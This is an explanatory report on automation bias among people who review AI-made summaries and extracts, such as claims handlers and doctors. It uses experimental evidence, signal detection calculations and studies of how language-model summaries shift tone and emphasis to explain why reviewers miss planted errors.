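# Automation bias in the review of AI-assembled material: do human reviewers catch manipulated or mislabelled content?

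## What is automation bias, and what does a reviewer of AI-assembled material see?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it among people flying simulated aircraft. It now matters in offices too, because claims handlers, benefits caseworkers and asylum caseworkers increasingly base decisions on AI-assembled material. This material is a summary, extract, draft or evidence bundle that an AI system has made from the documents in a file. The reviewer is the person who must check it before a decision is made. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

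An insurance claim for water damage can illustrate three terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose the AI draft recommends payment, but a plumber's report in the same file dates the leak to a month before the policy began. A handler who reads both and pays anyway, because the draft flagged no problem, shows *automation bias*. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. For example, after two hundred clean summaries, the handler stops opening the documents behind them. This can do no harm for months, since the summaries may well be right. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong and that the person could have found to be wrong. A handler over-relies on the AI if they pay the £4,200 repair bill given in its extract when the scanned invoice, which they could easily have opened, says £2,400. This would not count as over-reliance if the invoice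 had never reached the file, because even a careful handler could not have found the error.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong AI output, as when the system marks an honest claim as a duplicate and the handler refuses it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the AI did not point it out, as when the photograph of the ruined carpet shows a different house and the handler does not notice because no warning appears on the screen.

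These two names are slightly misleading, because a commission error need not involve doing anything. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system with some faulty alerts. The commission error in that experiment was failing to prescribe a safe medicine after a false alarm. The experiment also included cases with no alerts, which provided a baseline. Students missed 49% of the genuine prescribing errors without alerts and 78% when the alerts were faulty, and only the difference can count as automation bias. Without such a baseline, a count of the mistakes in an AI-assisted office is weak evidence of the bias.

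### From the control room to the cockpit

Concern about how well people monitor automated systems is older than the term "automation bias". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants where engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine. People are bad at this. In vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

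Bainbridge's more serious point is that the operator is given an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than any person could, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

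Part of this carries over to claims work. A handler who glances at a summary to see whether it looks acceptable is doing just what Bainbridge described, and one who has only ever worked from summaries may never learn what a suspicious invoice looks like. Unlike an operator whose plant keeps running while they think, a handler can stop and open the invoice. The obstacle is that an office using summaries to save reading time loses that saving if every reviewer reads the whole file.

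Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists working with NASA, studied the problem in pilots. For *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues tested airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays, on simulated flights designed to give them opportunities for omission and commission errors. The paper defines automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so on this definition the computer's output takes the place of a search for evidence.

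In *Automation*, the final report on one stage of the NASA work, Skitka tested whether people overlook more when a computer is helping them. Each of 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges, and had to respond to 100 events over eight short trials. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended the wrong response, contradicting instruments that the students knew were always accurate. Students followed the wrong recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student rejected all six wrong recommendations, while 23% followed all of them.

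Blind faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were, and they followed it anyway. Students with the aid also gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Anyone who looked only at these totals would have judged the aid a success and missed what happened on the events where it failed.

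The undergraduates' joystick task was very different from a claims handler's work, and it was easier in one respect, because they had instruments they could trust completely. The documents a reviewer would use to check a summary may themselves be forged.

Researchers had studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought the two together and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They argue that bias overlaps with complacency because in both cases the person gives too little attention to information that would have contradicted the machine. People can also look at information without giving it enough attention. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked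 at everything they needed and still made commission errors, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". So a log showing that a handler opened the invoice doesn't prove that the handler compared it with the summary.

Automation bias probably affects claims reviewers even when they work on one file at a time. Lyell and colleagues found that students working through one patient at a time made both kinds of error, and that interruptions made no significant difference. This differs from what they describe as the prevailing view in the field, that the problem is limited to people handling several tasks at once.

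The distinction between automation bias and complacency is still useful despite the joint account. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tied automation bias to incorrect advice from a decision aid, and complacency to missing advice. They looked at incorrect advice after repeated exposure to an aid that had worked correctly, which is roughly the position of a handler whose last two hundred summaries were fine.

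### The path of a file

In an invented car insurance claim, the claimant uploads twelve photographs, a repairer emails an invoice, the police send a report, and the insurer's telephone system records the first call. These are the source documents. Software then turns scans and speech into text, drops duplicates and selects the passages that seem relevant to the claim. A language model writes a one-page summary of this selection, perhaps with a draft decision at the end.

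The system then attaches source labels, though some systems do this earlier. A source label is a visible statement of where an item came from or how it was made, such as "supplied by claimant" or "AI-generated". The software may take the label from a provenance record, which is signed data, attached to a file, that states the file's origin and editing history. The reviewer then reads the page, opens some or none of the underlying documents, and decides whether to pay the claim, refuse it or refer it to an investigator.

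By this point the reviewer may see very little of the submitted material. Photographs lose the most information when reduced to text. The description "dent in rear bumper" is the same whether the dent was real or edited into the photo, and it leaves out any odd shadow that might have exposed the edit.

Four faults can reach the reviewer along this path, and it pays to keep them separate because different checks find them.

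A *manipulated source item* is a photograph, document, recording or text that someone altered or fabricated to deceive. The AI system may have processed the item correctly. If the claimant has changed the total on the invoice from £900 to £2,900, an accurate summary gives £2,900, and a reviewer who compares the two finds that they agree. The reviewer can detect the change only by examining the invoice closely or calling the repairer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts scams and fraud among the well-documented uses of AI-generated content, but adds that systematic data on how common such harms are remain limited.

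A *false statement in the summary* occurs when the AI system misreports genuine documents. For example, the police report dates the collision to 3 May, but the summary dates it to 3 March, before the policy started. A reviewer who compares the summary with the police report can find the error in seconds.

The same comparison can fail when the fault is a missing fact. Suppose the police report mentions a neighbour who saw the dent a week before the supposed collision, and the summary leaves the neighbour out. A conscientious reviewer could trace every sentence in the summary back to its source, find each one true, and never learn about the neighbour. To find the gap, the reviewer has to start from the documents and ask what ought to be in the summary, which is much slower.

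The remaining fault is a *wrong or absent label*, which can occur even when the content itself is unaltered. For example, a picture copied from a sales website is labelled "taken by claimant at scene", or an AI-generated picture has no label in a system that marks other AI-generated pictures, so the reviewer takes it for a real photograph.

A reviewer who acts on the false date makes a commission error, and one who never learns of the neighbour makes an omission error. The altered invoice can lead to a commission error if the draft relies on it, or an omission error if the draft merely contains no warning about it. If no reviewer could have spotted the forgery, missing it may not be over-reliance at all. Researchers usually plant one kind of fault and measure how often people catch it, so a result about false statements is at best indirect evidence about forged photographs.

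### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy, the share of all items that reviewers judge correctly, is a poor measure of whether AI summaries have made an insurer's reviewers worse at catching manipulated items. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, accuracy mixes how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart with how readily the person gives one answer rather than the other. In a worked example from *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of course notes from the University of Birmingham, two methods are each correct 80% of the time. One has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while the other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 38%. The second method distinguishes the two kinds of case considerably better, and it also gives "yes" answers far more readily.

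Signal detection theory separates the two components. Imagine that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Manipulated items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the share of manipulated items that the reviewer flags, and F the share of genuine items that the reviewer flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard reference for the calculations, of which two matter here:

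d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two groups as the reviewer perceives them, and it is zero when the reviewer flags both groups equally often. *Response bias*, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the reviewer leans neither way and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag. Both formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in each group, and a single pair of values for H and F is not enough to confirm this.

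Suppose a reviewer working from the documents flags 60% of manipulated items and 10% of genuine ones. With AI summaries, the same reviewer flags 40% of manipulated items and 5% of genuine ones. Accuracy also depends on how common manipulation is, and the table assumes 100 manipulated items among 2,000.

| | From the documents | With AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated items flagged (H) | 60% | 40% |
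| Genuine items flagged (F) | 10% | 5% |
| Manipulated items caught, of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Genuine items wrongly flagged, of 1,900 | 190 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.51 | 0.95 |

Accuracy has gone up even though the reviewer catches a third fewer forgeries. Genuine items are so numerous that 95 fewer false alarms outweigh 20 more missed forgeries. A reviewer who flagged nothing would be even more accurate, at 95%.

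In the last two rows, sensitivity fell slightly, from 1.53 to 1.39, while the threshold c nearly doubled. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.53 and only the threshold had moved, the share of manipulated items caught would still have dropped from 60% to about 43%. Greater reluctance to flag items therefore accounts for most of the twenty-point drop, and reduced sensitivity for about three points.

The remedy depends on whether the summaries changed the reviewer's threshold or their sensitivity. If the insurer could persuade this reviewer to return to the old threshold while keeping the summaries, the reviewer's catch rate would recover to about 57%, but they would also flag about 11% of genuine items. If the summaries had instead hidden the signs of forgery, sensitivity would have collapsed, and urging the reviewer to be more suspicious would mostly have produced more false alarms.

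With 100 manipulated and 100 genuine items in each condition, and independent answers, the standard error on the change in d′ would be about 0.33, so a fall of 0.14 could not be distinguished from no change. The 0.44 rise in c would be detectable, because its standard error would be about 0.16. Small tests can also produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives a conventional correction that replaces 0 with 1/N and 1 with (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. A reviewer who misses all of 20 planted forgeries then gets an H of 5%, which reflects the size of the test as much as the reviewer's performance.

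## How often do reviewers accept wrong AI output, and when do they stop checking?

In the experiments described here, people accepted from less than a fifth to about four fifths of the wrong output that researchers had planted, depending on who was checking and the kind of mistake.

### Checking figures from a table

One experiment resembles a claims handler's check of a figure extracted from an invoice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports to 2,784 US crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each table came with a single value, "according to the AI", which the participant had to accept or mark as incorrect. The researchers had actually written the values by hand, and modelled the errors on those a language model had made on similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came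 with a wrong value.

People caught 82% of the values with a slip in the digits and about 77% of those copied from a cell for the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that came from the right place but broke a counting rule, such as the rule that the value must cover the whole company. A simple average over the four kinds of error, counting wrong year and wrong category separately, suggests that people accepted about a third of the wrong values.

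The counting rules were printed on every screen, so accepting a value that broke them counts as over-reliance. But much of it probably had little to do with deferring to the AI. On one table the suggested value was right, but reviewers had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this, and only 21% of answers were correct. People who defer to the AI would have got it right. A claims handler is in a similar position when the extract gives the correct total from the invoice but includes an item that the policy excludes. Comparing the extract with the invoice will not help a handler who does not know the exclusion.

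Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so the one-third figure cannot measure automation bias. The experiment can show the effects of three factors that the researchers varied at random.

In the study by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. They marked fewer values as incorrect, so they let more wrong values through and raised fewer false alarms. In signal-detection terms, this looks mostly like a higher threshold, c. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. Beck and colleagues describe a weak tendency to save effort by under-reporting errors, and ask whether loan officers would do the same if rejecting an AI recommendation required extra paperwork. Claims handlers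 face the same imbalance if they must write a reason for overriding a draft but not for accepting it.

The study also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence about incentives in general, because the average participant could expect to gain only about 7.5p.

The remaining factor was the AI's early accuracy. Its first three values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this difference had no measurable effect on how participants handled the next seven.

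Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more than any of these. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about them. The more sceptical participants caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were keen on AI.

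These results are not enough to conclude that an insurer should staff its review team with sceptics. The experiment did not assign attitudes at random, and the sceptics also rejected more of the right values. The design favoured suspicion because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Flagging an extra five in every hundred of both right and wrong values would raise a reviewer's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in this experiment, but lower it by 4.9 points in an office where 1% of values are wrong.

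### Doctors and medical students given wrong advice

Medical experiments have better-qualified participants, and a few, including the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, have a proper baseline. In that experiment, students missed more genuine errors when the alerts were faulty, and they also obeyed false alarms. They withheld a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios where an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% where there were no alerts. They did so even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and each alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference.

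Relying on the alerts was still a reasonable policy. With correct alerts, students missed only 8% of the genuine errors, far fewer than with no alerts. If students behaved the same way regardless of the system's reliability, the alerts would reduce missed errors overall as long as they worked correctly in more than about 41% of scenarios.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, appraises in detail an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists,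 from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

The three groups were within three points of one another when the suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced were right more than twice as often as the beginners. A department that looked only at results from cases where the software was correct could not tell which of its staff could catch an error.

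Language models give their advice as a written diagnosis with reasons. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. Half could consult the model's unaltered recommendations, while the rest could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the patients.

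Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right for 76.1% of patients, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors offered flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three.

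That would be a much milder effect than Dratsch found in radiologists, perhaps partly because participants didn't have to look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably include some doctors who never read the planted errors. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the AI course. The trial therefore shows that doctors can still be misled after such training, but not whether the training helps.

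AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations, with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Even professionals made these omission errors, but the group was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes.

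| Experiment and measure | With right output | Without AI output | With wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues: prescribing errors caught | 91.7% | 50.9% | 22.2% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, inexperienced | 79.7% | – | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, very experienced | 82.3% | – | 45.5% |
| ChatGPT trial: reasoning score | 84.9% | – | 73.3% (half the cases wrong) |
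| NHS readers: cancers found that the AI missed | – | 71% | 39% |

The dashes in the table mark missing baselines. Without a baseline, a fall from the first column to the last combines the loss of correct help with the harm done by wrong output. In Lyell's experiment, the fall was about 70 points, of which 41 came from lost help and 29 from harm done by the faulty alerts. Nobody can split the radiologists' 60-point fall this way, so quoting it as the size of automation bias overstates what the experiment measured. The finding that wrong output can leave professionals worse off than no output is still fairly secure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals fell significantly below their baseline when the AI was wrong.

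### The dispute over experts

Not everyone finds the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people working with AI recommendations and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it had recruited workers on Amazon's crowdwork site for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts doing a realistic version of their own job, and there the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also had experts on realistic tasks. (The breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias, one more than the total given, so the tally is approximate.)

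Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias reported in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, the crowdworker results would be weak evidence of how a claims handler behaves when their name goes on the decision.

The pattern is worth taking seriously, but it does not establish the explanation. The experts in these studies differed from the crowdworkers in motivation, knowledge and task, and comparing across studies cannot separate the three. The only direct test of motivation among the experiments here is Beck's bonus, which had no effect and was probably too small to have one. Dratsch's experiment is more informative about knowledge, because radiologists with different amounts of experience read the same images. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right about 26 percentage points more often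 than the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more often than not, on a task they perform every day.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies with bias asked for predictions, which nobody can verify from the data in front of them. Checking an extracted figure is a very different task. But Lyell and colleagues found no difference in automation bias between simple prescribing scenarios, with three medicines to consider, and complex ones, with eight. This is easy to explain for false alarms, since looking up the one medicine named in the alert takes the same time in either case, but harder for missed errors, since a careful student had to look up more medicines in the complex scenarios.

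The setting of Dratsch's experiment was also artificial, since the suggestions did not come from a real system and a wrong rating harmed no patient. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but that the experiment does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study from medical practice of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The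 rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. It should have been higher with AI support if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI had not marked them.

MASAI measured the net result of using a good system, not how radiologists responded when it was wrong, so they could still have relied much too heavily on its rare bad suggestions. Even so, its result is a reason not to treat the laboratory figures as forecasts. Professionals also do not accept all AI output. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez also describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers thought some doctors might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

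Experienced people doing their own work probably accept fewer wrong outputs than crowdworkers or students do. The only figure here from real cases is the one-in-four acceptance rate for false heart readings, which a reader can check by looking at the heart trace. It would be unwise to assume a lower rate for a claims handler who must find and read a twenty-page report to check the output.

### What a check costs

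Machines may not deserve all the blame for any of this. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it damaged their accuracy to a similar extent. Anyone who receives advice has to decide whether to verify it, and verifying takes time. A simple rule describes the choice of a reviewer who thinks only about their own time:

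check if p × L > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, L is the reviewer's loss if an error goes undetected, and C is the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose a handler believes that 1% of summaries are wrong. If she misses an error, she will spend 300 minutes reopening the file, answering a complaint and explaining herself to a manager. A check therefore saves her an average of 3 minutes (1% of 300). If checking means reading the full repair report, it takes 12 minutes, which is 9 more than it saves, so she will skip it. If the relevant line of the report is one click away and the check takes a minute, she saves 2 minutes on average and will make it. The 12-minute check would be worthwhile only if she believed that at least 4% of summaries were wrong.

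The rule overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes that a check always finds the error. Correcting this means multiplying the left-hand side by the chance that it does. Beck's participants caught 82% of slips in the digits, and at that rate the handler's gain falls from 3 minutes to about 2.5. They caught 31% of values that broke the counting rules, and at that rate the gain falls to 0.9 minutes, so even the one-minute check is no longer worth making. By this arithmetic, reviewers have the least reason to look for the errors that take the most knowledge to recognise.

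L includes only the handler's loss, and she may lose nothing from a wrongly refused claim if the claimant gives up. If L also included the claimant's loss, converted into minutes, the 12-minute check would be worth making whenever the claimant's loss from an error exceeded the equivalent of 900 minutes, or 15 hours. Most people would lose more than that if a £2,400 repair bill were wrongly refused, so skipping the check is a bad decision about the claim even though it is sensible for the handler's own working day.

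No experiment here tested the rule itself, and people surely don't carry out the multiplication, but some of the evidence fits the rule. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to corroborate. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors in screening while the GPT-4 trial was disappointing. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as if there had been no advice, so a model can be better than its users without helping them much. If the hypothesis is right, an AI summary of a long claims file has the same problem as the written diagnosis, because checking it for omissions means reading the file.

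When reviewers are short of time, checking one file leaves less time for the next. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports that reviews of the field in 2025 found that automation bias was more common when people had to decide under time pressure, and that it also affected highly experienced practitioners.

Checking may also take more effort as reviewers lose skill. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez warns that this was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. A claims handler who has stopped reading repair reports would presumably get slower at checking them too.

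### Clean runs and rare faults

The remaining quantity in the rule, p, is the reviewer's belief about how likely a summary is to be wrong, which comes most obviously from experience with the system. If the handler starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts her estimate at 1/(n + 2) after n correct summaries in a row. After three, she puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 20%, and a 12-minute check is well worth making. After 23, her estimate has fallen to 4% and the check is barely worth making. From then on she has no reason to make it, unless she finds an error first. A one-minute check remains worthwhile until she has seen 298 correct summaries.

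On this account, a good early record makes people stop checking. Direct evidence is mixed. Beck and colleagues found no effect of the first three suggestions, and suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables couldn't change, or may have judged each table afresh. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, cites an experiment with a similar result, in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones. But Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Dratsch's study doesn't settle the question, because every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions at the start, which left no group for comparison.

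These experiments were all short. Beck's participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but people speed up anyway as they get used to a screen. Beck and colleagues say the task, which ended after ten tables, may have been too short to reveal changes in behaviour over time. Experiments that last minutes cannot rule out an effect that builds up over two hundred files.

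These experiments also differ from office work in how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong in four of Beck's seven scored tables, half of the altered ChatGPT cases, 12 of Dratsch's 40 test images and half of Lyell's scenarios with alerts. Sánchez observes that 12 in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Real reviewers meet far fewer errors, so they might seem to be in less danger than these figures imply.

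They do meet fewer errors, but they may well miss a larger share of them. Vision researchers call this the prevalence effect: people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss more of the targets when few of the images contain one. Signal detection theory shows how this can happen even if the searcher sees just as well as before. For a person who wants to be right as often as possible, and who is looking for faults that occur in a proportion p of items, the best threshold is

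c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If half the items are faulty, the best threshold for a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 is 0, and the reviewer catches 84% of the faults. If one item in ten is faulty, the best threshold rises to 1.10 and the catch rate falls to 46%. If one in a hundred is faulty, the threshold is 2.30 and the reviewer catches 10%. The reviewer's eyesight and diligence are the same in all three cases. When faults are rare, almost every suspicion is a false alarm, so a reviewer who wants to be right learns to ignore all but the strongest.

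The calculation treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. An insurer that cares more about missed faults would want a lower threshold, and would accept more false alarms. The prevalence effect also may not carry over from reading images to reading summaries. Even so, there is no good reason to assume that a reviewer who catches two thirds of planted errors in a test with many errors would catch the same share in a year of ordinary claims.

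Reviewers who stop checking also stop learning how reliable the AI is. The handler estimated p by comparing summaries with the documents. Once she no longer opens the documents, she cannot tell a wrong summary from a right one, so her confidence stays the same even if a software update doubles the error rate.

Something similar happened with a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge how the model performed across all patients. A claims handler has even less information. She may hear about a wrong summary when a claimant complains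 of being underpaid, but overpaid claimants have no reason to call.

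## What does an AI summary change or leave out, and do readers notice?

The summary of the car insurance claim described earlier misled by leaving out a witness, but an accurate summary can also mislead in other ways. Suppose a homeowner claims for a roof that leaked after a storm on 12 January. The file holds forty documents totalling sixty pages, and an AI system reduces it to one page with no false sentences.

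The most obvious risk is selection. A summary of a storm-damage claim might cover the claim form, the surveyor's visit and the repair estimate, but omit a roofer's quote from October for replacing missing tiles on the same slope. Order also matters, because people tend to give more weight to what they read first. The surveyor's doubts look like a formality if the summary opens with the claimant's account of the storm and leaves the doubts until the last line.

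*Lost qualifiers* are easy to overlook. The surveyor wrote that the damage was consistent with the storm, but that he could not reach the north slope. The summary includes the finding but omits the limit on his inspection. It also changes the *tone* of another remark without getting any fact wrong. The surveyor called an earlier repair "a bodge that was bound to fail", which becomes "a previous repair of limited durability".

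The last distortion on this page is a *smoothed contradiction*. The claimant said on the telephone that water was coming in on 11 January, but the date on the claim form is 12 January. The summary has water entering "around 12 January", which fits both. An investigator would have wanted to see both dates, because if water was coming in on the 11th, the leak came before the storm.

A handler who compares the page with its sources can find the lost qualifier and the softened tone by reading the whole passage, not just the matching phrase. To find the contradiction, the handler must open both the call record and the form. The comparison never turns up the October quote, because no sentence on the page leads to it.

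If the page has 15 sentences and each takes a minute to trace, checking them all for false statements takes 15 minutes. Checking for omissions means reading all sixty pages, which takes two hours at two minutes a page. Spot checks are also less likely to find omissions. A handler who traces five of the 15 sentences at random has a one-in-three chance of checking a given false one, but a handler who opens five of the forty documents at random has a one-in-eight chance of opening the October quote.

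Some omissions are easier to notice than this suggests. A handler who expects a police reference in every theft claim will see that it is missing. The missing October quote is harder to notice because handlers don't expect one in a storm claim.

### How often models change the tone or the emphasis

Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, 2025). On average, the models changed the sentiment of the text in 26.42% of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in 10.12%.

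The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains both measures. For sentiment, another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any mismatch counted as a change. For emphasis, the researchers cut each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A summary counted as over-weighting the opening if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

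That version covered four models. Alessa and colleagues added two newer ones, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, after a peer reviewer asked for them.

| Model | Sentiment changed: reviews | Sentiment changed: interviews | Opening over-weighted: reviews | Opening over-weighted: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
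| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

All six models are small or old by the standards of October 2026. The training data for Llama-3-8B ended in March 2023, and the two added models date from 2025. However, the newer models in this study scored worse on average on both measures, so the results don't suggest that newer models have solved the problem.

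The emphasis score measures imbalance in coverage, not how much a summary leaves out. On the reviews, Gemma-3's summaries had an average similarity of 0.896 to the middle third, higher than the 0.848 that GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries had to the first third. Judged by similarity, Gemma-3 may have covered the middle well and the opening even better. The score also ignores the final third, where a chronological claims file would have its latest and perhaps most damaging report.

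The sentiment figures have a different weakness, because an unknown part of the measured change is probably classifier error. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's classification agreed with the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on a review and on its summary, the two labels would disagree in about 15% of cases even if the summaries changed nothing. That is roughly what the study found on reviews for three of the four older models. The disagreement caused by classifier error is probably lower than 15%, since a review and its summary have much the same content, so the mistakes are surely not independent, and some of the 8% may be customers whose stars did not match their words.

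Most of the changes were also mild. In the interviews, the most common shift was from negative to neutral, which occurred in 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries by the four original models. Complete reversals between positive and negative were very rare. A shift from negative to neutral could matter a good deal in a claims office, where a surveyor's misgivings are often the most useful information in the file.

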